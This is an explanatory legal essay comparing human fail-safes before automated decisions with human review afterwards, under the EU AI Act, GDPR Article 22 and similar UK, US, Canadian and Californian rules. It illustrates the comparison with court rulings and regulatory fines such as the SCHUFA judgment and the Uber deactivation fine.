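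Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. Companies must do the same before they first use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the supervisory authority. Article 27 does not require the assessment to state what happens to a case that no one has checked, though it would be a natural place to record this.

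National law might be able to require a person to confirm or stop an output. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a law journal article, argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard, so national authorities can demand more from public bodies. By contrast, it regards providers' duties as fully harmonised across the EU. If this is right, a country that wanted a person to confirm every decision to stop someone's benefits would do better to impose that requirement on its own agencies than on the companies that sell them software.

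### An explanation afterwards

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from a deployer of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions that the deployer bases on the output of most kinds of Annex III system, if the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them similarly significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides for it, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

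Article 86 applies after the decision has been made and does not require anyone to reconsider it, so it is not a fail-safe. It could still help show that a fail-safe had failed. If the benefits agency had to explain the system's role in stopping a claimant's payments, an honest answer might be that the system recommended it and a caseworker approved the recommendation after four seconds. The claimant could use that answer in an appeal.

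### When the duties begin

Articles 14, 26 and 27 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the systems listed in Annex III, but a week earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the articles to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but amended Article 27 to let deployers refer to their data protection assessments instead of repeating the work.

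If a system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that this exemption extends to new copies of the same model. A company could buy a hiring system in 2029 and owe its applicants none of these duties, provided that the first copy went on sale before December 2027 and the design has not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

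It is less clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, except for provisions with their own dates. On that reading, the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a deployer could argue that it applies to no systems until December 2027.

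The EU gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Standards matter because a provider that follows an official one can presume that it complies with the Act, and few providers would want to guess what "effectively" overseeing a system means. The late standards are a better reason to postpone providers' duties than deployers', because a deployer such as a benefits agency does not need a technical standard to train its caseworkers and give them the authority to reject an output.

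The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 26, but the amended text sets no deadline. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026. The Commission could usefully clarify in its guidelines on Article 14 whether a "safe state" includes the people whose cases the system has already processed.

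## Human intervention under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions about people since May 2018, while the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest. The GDPR applies to any software that processes personal data, including programs that only follow rules written by people, so it would have covered a scheme like Robodebt in Europe.

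Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision if a person plays a meaningful part in it before it takes effect. Without that involvement, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, in which case the affected person can usually demand that someone review it afterwards. The GDPR uses the term "human intervention" only for this later review, although regulators often use it for both kinds of involvement.

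### Article 22 step by step

Suppose an online bank's software refuses a woman's loan application while no staff are at work. Under Article 22(1), she has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on her.

The word "right" in Article 22(1) of the GDPR suggests that a decision-maker does nothing wrong until the person affected objects. The EU's data protection authorities reject that reading in their guidelines, which Zwenne (2022) quotes in lecture slides on profiling. They treat Article 22(1) as a general ban that applies whether or not the person objects, and the Court of Justice of the European Union took the same view in 2023. This matters most to people like Patti Jo Cahoo, who deleted emails from a Michigan agency, because a ban would protect them even if they never claimed a right.

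The bank's refusal is serious enough for the ban to apply, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Smaller effects are harder to classify. In August 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote to the national tax administration about more than 100 tools that select cases for closer attention. In the annexes to that letter, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the authority takes the view that neither a light, routine check nor a greater chance that the inspector will find a real mistake normally affects a taxpayer significantly.

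That can change if the tax administration keeps the flag and shares it with other agencies, or if the same people are flagged every year. The authority gives the example of chronically ill people with low incomes who deduct large medical costs. If a tool picks one return in 20 at random, a taxpayer can expect one check in 20 years. Someone whose illness triggers a rule every year can expect 20 checks in that time, which together may be significant even if no single check is.

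The ban has three exceptions, as Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, a law firm's commentary, sets out. An organisation may use automated decisions if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- the law permits it;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Our bank would probably rely on the first or the third. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a tax office usually cannot, so it needs a law that also contains suitable measures to protect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. The Netherlands has a general provision that allows public bodies to automate decisions, but the authority considers it inadequate because it leaves the public body to work out the protective measures. Each automated process therefore needs its own check of whether general administrative law protects people well enough. The rules are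 stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or consent for an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list these safeguards for decisions that a law permits, and lets the legislator choose which safeguards to require.

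None of the safeguards in Article 22(3) pauses the decision, so the woman's loan stays refused while she waits for somebody to read her objection. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, the bank has a month to tell her what it has done about her request, and it can take two more months if it is complex. A wait that long may only annoy some applicants, but it could ruin someone who has lost her income. She also has to know that she can ask. In a survey by the Dutch authority, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware of this right, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

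### Two jobs for a person

In its letter to the tax administration, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens rejects the idea that an organisation can satisfy Article 22 by letting software decide and having staff deal with complaints. Human intervention after the decision does not make an otherwise forbidden automated decision lawful. The organisation must first have an exception to rely on, and some of the exceptions then require human intervention.

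The tax administration would rather call the earlier job a "meaningful human contribution". That would have avoided some confusion, but the authority kept one term for both jobs because in both cases it asks whether the involvement is meaningful.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) explains that a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. If a loan officer studies a woman's application and refuses it, she has no right under Article 22(3) to have a second person look at it. On this point she has fewer rights than someone turned down by software alone, although other laws may let her appeal and the rest of the GDPR still applies.

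This is a reasonable trade if the officer studied the application. If the officer only clicked "refuse", the applicant gets no proper check beforehand, and the bank will probably also deny her the safeguards she should have had afterwards. The bank has a motive to overstate what its officer does, because it can then avoid having to find an exception, provide the safeguards and explain the automated decision. The authorities anticipated this and wrote in their guidelines that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement".

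Article 22 does not require a fail-safe, but the simplest way to stay outside its scope is to let a decision take effect only after a person has reviewed it. The Dutch authority told the tax administration that, unless a specific law provides otherwise, the significant effects of a risk selection may begin only after meaningful human involvement. If the inspector is ill, the return waits and the taxpayer is not affected in the meantime.

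With a switch, the legal position may differ from one file to the next. Suppose a benefits system stops payments at midnight unless a caseworker objects, and she gets through 60 of the day's 100 files. If she assessed those 60 properly, the agency could argue that a person took part in each of those decisions. The other 40 are solely automated because nobody took part in them, even though the agency employs a reviewer and the same software produced all 100 decisions.

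### When a score is already the decision

A bank may leave its decisions to staff but give them a score that another company has calculated. In Germany that company is often SCHUFA, a private credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. One applicant whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

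The Court of Justice disagreed in its December 2023 judgment in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

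The Court was worried that the law would have a gap if only the lender's action counted as a decision. The applicant could not then use Article 22 against SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the lender she could question usually would not know. Treating the score as a decision puts the duties on the company that can fulfil them. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether a national law permitted such scoring.

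Under the judgment, requiring a loan officer to sign every refusal does not always keep the decision outside Article 22. If she nearly always follows the score, the agency that produced it has already made an automated decision. The agency's duties therefore depend on how closely its customers follow its scores, and it may be unable to observe this.

The Court set no figure for "strongly", and the rate at which staff agree with scores does not show how much they rely on them. Suppose loan officers refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. They may be following the score or responding to the same missed payments that lowered it. The lender could test this by removing the score from some files. If the officers still refuse 90 out of 100 similar applicants, the score makes little difference. If they refuse only 40, more than half of the original refusals depended on it.

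Authorities have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under the article. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' sites.

A person who wants to challenge a score needs to know how it was produced. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a person in her position is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula is not enough. It might be enough to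 tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The Dutch authority published draft guidance on explanations in April 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation*, organisations would have to give everyone a general explanation of how they make automated decisions, including how much weight they give to different factors. They would also have to give anyone who asks a personal explanation linking that person's data to the result. This would make later human intervention more useful, because a woman who learns that an old debt in someone else's name lowered her score can tell the reviewer what to check.

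### What makes involvement meaningful

According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, human involvement is meaningful if a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences. Being able to change the result is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because an official who can override the software may never consider whether to do so.

The authority explained its view in a March 2025 consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), and published a final version that July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the final version, which covers people, technology, process and organisational governance. In it, the authority expects reviewers to look beyond the software's inputs, receive training, and have a manageable workload and real authority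 to override the system.

Draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, dealt mainly with the person who takes part before a decision, though the authority considers most of it relevant to human intervention afterwards too. The authority described the guidance as a tool and not a checklist. Its summary of the consultation responses, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), reports that several organisations asked what legal status the guidance would have. It is the regulator's guidance on the GDPR, so a court could still disagree with it.

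Much of the guidance concerns what the reviewer knows. Reviewers should be able to consider everything relevant to the decision, including information that the software does not have, and they need permission to use that information and their common sense. An algorithm might flag a warehouse worker as slow because he clocked in late, when his manager could see that he had been at the dentist. It might treat a huge amount as a sign of fraud when someone had only misplaced a comma. A blank address field can mean that a person's address is secret for her protection.

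The authority repeats the point in its letter to the tax administration, warning that an assessment may not be meaningful enough if the official cannot take individual circumstances into account. By that standard, review by an official who could only compare the dates in Ms Čakarević's file with the twelve-month limit might not have counted as meaningful involvement. The guidance would have given the official a reason to consider whether the demand for repayment was proportionate, though it would not have settled that question.

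A reviewer may also have formal authority that she cannot use. The draft describes a manager who receives an alert that an employee is underperforming. He sees that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to correct it. In Poland, a handbook warned staff at public employment offices that the system recorded every change they made. They rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes. Employers do need some record of overrides to notice bad ones. The Dutch authority says organisations should check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for mistakes, though this is hard to do in practice.

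The reviewer also needs enough time, but the authority sets no minimum because a sensible amount depends on the decision. It cites research on content moderators who had a few seconds to review each post that an algorithm had flagged. The researcher concluded that the moderators were there partly to give an impression of human control. The reviewer must also understand roughly how the software reaches its results. An Austrian court has ruled that organisations must train and instruct staff not to adopt those results uncritically. If nobody knows both the subject and the software well enough, the authority suggests that a team share the work.

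The timing of human involvement also matters. If software gives a teacher attendance figures and test results, she can form her own view of a pupil. If it labels the pupil a "slacker" and she has to confirm the label, it has nearly made the decision already. The authority accepts that a thorough assessment at this late stage can still be meaningful. This matters for fail-safes because most human review comes at the end of the process.

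These standards are demanding, and organisations do not always know whether they meet them. The Dutch tax administration reported human involvement for more than three quarters of its selection tools and none for almost 15%. For a few tools, it did not know whether humans were involved. The authority did not accept the reported involvement as proof that humans were meaningfully involved, and asked the tax administration to investigate. It also observed that human involvement is not always necessary, since some selections do not significantly affect anyone.

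### Uber's automatic deactivations

Uber, the taxi platform, has lost both kinds of Article 22 dispute. A court found that its employees did too little when they looked at cases, and in a separate dispute a regulator found that nobody had looked at the cases.

The first dispute began when Uber accused several drivers in the UK and Portugal of fraud and deactivated their accounts. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, and a district court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023, holding that the involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown, for example, what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The decisions were therefore automated, and Uber had to explain them to the drivers.

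Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023) reports that an Amsterdam court ordered Uber in October 2023 to pay that sum to the fired drivers because it had not sufficiently explained the automated firings. Uber would owe another €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The earlier ruling shows that a company relying on human involvement bears the risk when the facts are unclear. It has to be able to prove what its reviewers did, and a job title or a line in a process chart is not enough.

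The second dispute began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens led the investigation. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million for sending their data outside the EU.

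In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022, and for not telling drivers enough about them. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers its systems flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those of drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decision-making. The effects were significant because drivers could not earn money through Uber without an account.

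In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reported for Reuters that Uber's systems might flag suspected fraud when a driver appeared to have taken a detour to raise the fare or accepted a trip without meaning to complete it. Both are hard to judge from data alone, since a detour, for example, can also be explained by a closed road.

Uber disputed the decision and called the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations for low ratings, which contradicts the regulator. Uber said few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

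The figure of 126 covers only one year of the period and one of the two reasons for deactivation, so it is little help in estimating how many drivers Uber suspended over suspected fraud. If those suspensions were brief, each driver lost less income, but a few days without pay can still matter to someone who lives on fares.

Uber also pointed out that drivers could dispute a suspension. But human review after a decision could help Uber only if one of the exceptions applied. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch data protection authority, said in a statement quoted by PPC Land that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

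Uber could have checked first in some cases and still suspended drivers immediately in others. If a passenger reports an assault, it may be right to suspend the driver at once and have a person examine the report within hours. If a detour looks suspicious, Uber could leave the account open while an employee looks at the route, since being wrong would probably cost a passenger one inflated fare.

The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, and the maximum is 4%. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's October 2026 notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. No court had given a final ruling by then, so the regulator's findings, including the disputed one about permanent deactivations, could still change.

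### Police decisions

The GDPR does not apply when the police or prosecutors process personal data to deal with crime. A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, similarly bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them (Article 11). The only exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises, which makes sense because a suspect has no contract with the police and can hardly give free consent.

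The authorising law must at least let the person obtain human intervention. In this respect the directive is stricter than the GDPR, which does not specify which safeguards a law must include when it permits an automated decision. But a suspect might use this right only after an arrest, so the right does not replace a check before officers act.

### The United Kingdom's new rules

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, in the UK's version of the GDPR. They took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In the EU, the word "meaningful" comes from regulators' guidance, not from Article 22 itself. To judge whether human involvement is meaningful, a UK organisation must consider, among other things, how far it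 reached the decision by profiling.

The UK no longer bans most automated decisions. Article 22B still tightly restricts significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. For other significant decisions, an organisation needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data and must provide the safeguards in Article 22C, which require it to tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

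In its Child Benefit enquiries, for example, HMRC would have less reason under the new rules to insist that staff had suspended each payment by hand. It could in principle let software suspend payments, provided that it used no sensitive data, complied with the rest of the law and gave parents the required safeguards. Parents would still be entitled to human intervention, but it might come after the payments had stopped. Human rights rules on proportionality would still apply, and could require an earlier check where the loss is severe.

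Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out signatures without scrutiny, or to accept weak forms of review. The UK regulator's guidance on the old Article 22 requires involvement to be active and more than a token gesture. The new definition is broad enough to accommodate that standard.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

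In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that could loosen the EU's rule. The changes are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital laws, and had not become law when the Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's duties, is separate.

The proposal would turn the right in Article 22(1) into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The conditions resemble the present exceptions, but an organisation could rely on the contract condition even if a person could have made the decision. At present, a bank has to explain why it needs software to decide on loans when its staff could do it.

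PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text. Uber could have argued more easily that automatic suspensions were necessary for its contracts with drivers. It would still have had to show that they were necessary, inform drivers properly and provide the safeguards in Article 22(3). The proposal would therefore weaken the reason to involve a person before a decision is made, but keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

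Recruitment will test the current rule, because the European Data Protection Board has chosen it as the topic that national authorities will examine together in the Board's 2027 coordinated enforcement action. Employers often use software to rank applications and have recruiters read only the highest-ranked ones. If 500 people apply and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications, she has a meaningful part in 20 decisions. The other 480 decisions rest on the ranking alone, and possibly nobody at the company has opened those applicants' files.

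## Fail-safe and human review compared

An employer could protect those 480 applicants by having a recruiter check every rejection before the email goes out. This is a human fail-safe, provided that no rejection goes out unchecked. The employer could instead let rejected applicants ask for a person to look again, which is human review and helps only those who ask.

### Seven questions

The answers in this table describe the usual case, and some laws depart from them.

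| Question | Human fail-safe | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a person in? | The system produces an output | Somebody objects to a decision |
| Before or after the effect? | Before | Usually after |
| Who has to start it? | The organisation | The affected person |
| What can the person do? | Approve, reject or change the output | Confirm, reverse or change the decision |
| What happens if no one acts? | The case stays in its safe state | The decision stands |
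| Who bears the cost of delay? | The organisation, if the safe state protects the affected person | The affected person, unless the request suspends the decision |
| What follows from a breach? | The decision itself may be unlawful | The person loses a chance to correct the decision, which may still be lawful |

Human review can correct only the decisions that people challenge. If a share *k* of wronged people ask for review and a share *s* of their requests succeed, review corrects a share *k* × *s* of the wrongful decisions, which is at most *k*. In Michigan, appeals resolved only about 7% of the fraud cases.

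A fail-safe isn't limited by how many people ask for a review, because the organisation sends every output to a reviewer. However, she may still miss most of the wrongful ones. If she catches only 5% of them, the fail-safe does less good than a review process that 10% of wronged people use and that corrects three quarters of their cases, or 7.5% overall.

The two arrangements also have opposite defaults. Suppose all the reviewers at two benefits agencies go on strike for a week. At the agency with a gate, no payments stop. At the agency that offers only review, the software goes on stopping payments and the complaints pile up. Managers at the first agency have an urgent reason to end the strike, while at the second, most of the harm falls on claimants.

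A gate shifts the burden of delay to the organisation only when the affected person already has what the decision would take away. Applicants still bear that burden under either arrangement, because they go without what they applied for while they wait.

The two reviewers may have the same powers but different information. The one who reviews a decision before it takes effect has the file, while the later one also has the affected person's objection, which may include a fact that nobody recorded. But the later reviewer may be reluctant to admit that her employer made a mistake, and by then correcting it may be expensive.

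The consequences of a breach depend on which rule was broken. If an EU employer's automatic rejections break the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR, the rejections are unlawful. If an exception to the ban applies but the employer ignores a request for human intervention, it has broken a separate duty. The applicant can complain about the ignored request but may have no ground for overturning the rejection.

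### A US memorandum that requires both

In April 2025, the head of the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which instructs US federal agencies to provide both safeguards. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, among other things.

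Item (v) of these practices, on human oversight, requires agencies to ensure that the AI has "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm". Item (vi) requires them to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions "timely human review and a chance to appeal". An agency can adapt an existing appeals process to meet this requirement. The memorandum states that each practice serves an independent purpose, so an agency cannot treat its appeals process as its fail-safe.

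A footnote to item (v) makes an exception for safety mechanisms that must act immediately. For example, if an AI system detects a gas leak, waiting for someone to approve closing a valve would be dangerous. The exception fits the engineering idea of a fail-safe, since the closed valve is the safe state. The agency must still work out suitable oversight for the system.

The footnote implies that a fail-safe would normally involve a person's approval, but item (v) does not require that. The memorandum does not define "fail-safe", so an agency could argue that software that shuts itself down after a fault is enough. Such a shutdown would not help someone whom the software wrongly rejects while it is working normally. The EU's data protection supervisor associates the term more closely with people. Its May 2026 checklist on human intervention states that high-risk processing requires "more formalised,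 robust, and fail-safe oversight processes" (EDPS, 2026).

The US memorandum's requirements for a fail-safe and for human review both have loopholes. Agencies need a fail-safe only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices", so an agency that has never checked outputs beforehand could cite that as a reason not to start. They need to offer human review only "when appropriate". An agency's chief AI officer can also waive either requirement for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or interfere too much with critical operations. The officer must put the reasons in writing and reconsider the waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Small, short pilot projects are exempt.

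An agency that neither follows the practices nor has a waiver must safely stop using the AI. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person who never got her review cannot sue under item (vi). She would have to rely on another law or the Constitution.

The memorandum is stricter than Article 22 in one respect. A system can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by adding someone to sign the results.

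### Other laws on the same grid

Laws on automated decisions differ mainly in whether they require a person to be involved before the decision takes effect, afterwards, or both. Two laws in the table, the EU's Digital Services Act and a California law on health insurance, cover only part of the subject.

| Rule | Before the effect | Afterwards | If no one acts | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
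| US memorandum M-25-21 | A fail-safe, when practicable | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | Depends on the fail-safe | The agency must stop using the AI |
| Canada's directive (2023 version) | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Existing ways to challenge a decision, at every level | No decision at levels III and IV. At levels I and II, the software's decision can take effect | Internal measures against the institution or staff |
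| EU Platform Work Directive | A person must decide to suspend or close a worker's account | The worker can request a review | The account stays open | National penalties |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | No requirement | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints | The platform's original decision stands | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | A qualified health professional must decide that treatment is unnecessary | Other state laws provide complaints and independent medical review | The software cannot refuse treatment, but the patient still lacks approval | Penalties from state regulators |

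Canada's federal government decides how much human involvement a system needs by scoring its likely impact. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, level I decisions tend to have brief, reversible effects and level IV decisions irreversible ones. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV people must be able to intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision. These rules are from the 2023 version. The government updated the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

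Reversibility is a sensible basis for deciding when a person must check a decision before it takes effect, because later review works best when someone can still undo the harm. But the level of protection applies to the whole system. If a decision has brief, reversible effects for most people but causes one person to lose her home, she still gets the same protection as everyone else.

The directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, as the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains. A department therefore has less to gain than an EU bank from exaggerating its staff's role in decisions. At the higher impact levels, departments must plan for the software becoming unavailable. The directive has no matching rule for an unavailable officer, whose absence leaves the case undecided. The delay protects someone who might lose a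 permit but hurts someone waiting for one.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies such as Uber that use software to manage workers. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on how Germany is implementing the directive, describes it as requiring people to make or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions. For decisions to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, the directive requires both. Article 10 requires a person to make the decision, and Article 11 lets the worker request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If Article 10 had applied to Uber's automatic deactivations, a person would have had to make each decision, even if drivers could dispute it afterwards.

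Few workers can rely on these rules yet. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having passed laws. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, which is listed with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About half of the remaining countries were debating legislation. Until their countries act, most of the approximately 43 million people in the EU who work through apps have only the GDPR and existing national law to protect them from automatic suspension.

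Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act is a pure review rule. Software may take down a post automatically, but if the post's author complains, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so the victim of a threat can challenge a false negative. Most review rules don't allow this, because people aren't told when a system has overlooked them.

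California's law, which took effect in January 2025, bars a health insurer's software from refusing, delaying or reducing treatment on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another qualified professional can decide that. If none is available, the insurer refuses nothing, which is the safe state, but the patient still has to wait for treatment. Requiring a human decision is not enough to protect patients, so California also sets insurers deadlines for these decisions, which are shorter when a patient's health is in serious danger.

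### How Articles 14 and 22 fit together

Once the AI Act's duties begin, an EU employer that uses AI to choose applicants will have to comply with both Article 14 of the Act and Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2021, while the Act was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities suggested in a joint opinion that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. An employer might conclude that complying with Article 14 also satisfies Article 22.

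Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this conclusion is mistaken, because the Act regulates what the provider builds and how the deployer organises oversight, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on how the whole process reaches a decision. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as the decision because lenders relied on it so heavily, even though their staff had the power to decide otherwise. Similarly, if a recruiter follows every ranking the software produces, the software may still have made the decisions, even if her employer trained her, warned her about automation bias and gave her full authority to overrule it.

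A court could read *SCHUFA* more narrowly. The judges were worried that, with two companies involved, some duties would fall to neither, which cannot happen if an employer runs its own software. But the authorities' guidelines and the Amsterdam ruling against Uber also look beyond a person's formal role, so Laux and Ruschemeier's conclusion does not depend on *SCHUFA* alone.

Baum and Laux compare how well the two articles protect people. As worded, Article 22 requires only that a person take part in the decision, so someone who approves everything could satisfy it. Article 14 requires that a person be able to oversee the system effectively. They conclude that a well-run fail-safe under Article 14 may protect people better than the human review that Article 22 seems to call for.

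Suppose one recruiter has to sign every rejection, and signs 480 in an hour, or one every seven and a half seconds. A second recruiter doesn't have to sign any, because the software sends the rejections at midnight, but she understands the software and has all day to look through them and stop any that seem wrong. Most applicants would be safer with the second recruiter.

Despite her good work, her employer may have followed Article 14 but broken Article 22, because the rejections she never opened are still solely automated. The first recruiter's employer has probably broken Article 22 too, because the authorities do not accept a signature without an assessment. Baum and Laux's criticism of Article 22 is therefore fair about its wording but less fair about how authorities now apply it.

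The two papers, which share an author, are compatible. Good oversight of a system is neither enough to take a decision outside Article 22 nor necessary for it. For example, recruiters might read every application carefully while using software that has no stop function. An employer can comply with both articles by having a well-prepared recruiter assess each rejection before it goes out.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that a provider can avoid Article 14 by deciding for itself that a system in one of the AI Act's sensitive areas is not high-risk. One possible ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. They object that people may rely too heavily even on software meant only to help them. Providers of hiring tools mostly cannot use this exemption, because the Act always treats a system in these areas as high-risk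 if it profiles people, and ranking applicants by personal characteristics normally involves profiling.

### One rejected applicant, four designs

A woman applies for a job. Her CV has a two-year gap because she was looking after a baby. The employer's software ranks 500 applicants and marks down anyone with a career gap, and the employer rejects the bottom 480, including her. The software identified her gap correctly, but the rule affects women more often than men, so rejecting her is unlawful indirect discrimination if the employer cannot justify the rule.

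Suppose 40 of the 480 rejections are wrongful for this reason. A recruiter who checks rejections beforehand catches 20 of them. Eight of the 40 people would complain if they could, and six would succeed. These numbers are invented to illustrate who benefits from each design.

| Design | Protected, of the 8 who would complain | Protected, of the 32 who never would | Wrongful rejections that stand |
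|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Fail-safe only | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Review only | 6 | 0 | 34 |
| Both | 7 | 16 | 17 |

**With neither safeguard**, the woman gets an automatic email and nobody at the company knows she applied. Automatic rejection is fairly common. The ICO's *meaningful human involvement*, a guidance page from the UK's data protection regulator, cites a survey in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and HR staff reported automating rejections entirely. The survey came from Zinc, which sells background checks. Some employers that automate rejections may still offer a review afterwards.

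**With only a fail-safe**, she has an even chance of a recruiter noticing the problem, whether or not she tends to complain. If the recruiter misses it, she has no way to have the decision reviewed.

The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a hiring manager who glances at a list of ten names that software has picked from 500 CVs, and invites all ten. No invitation goes out unless he approves it, but he never sees the other 490 applicants. To protect them, the employer has to ensure that no rejection counts until somebody has looked at the file, even if the applicant would simply never hear back.

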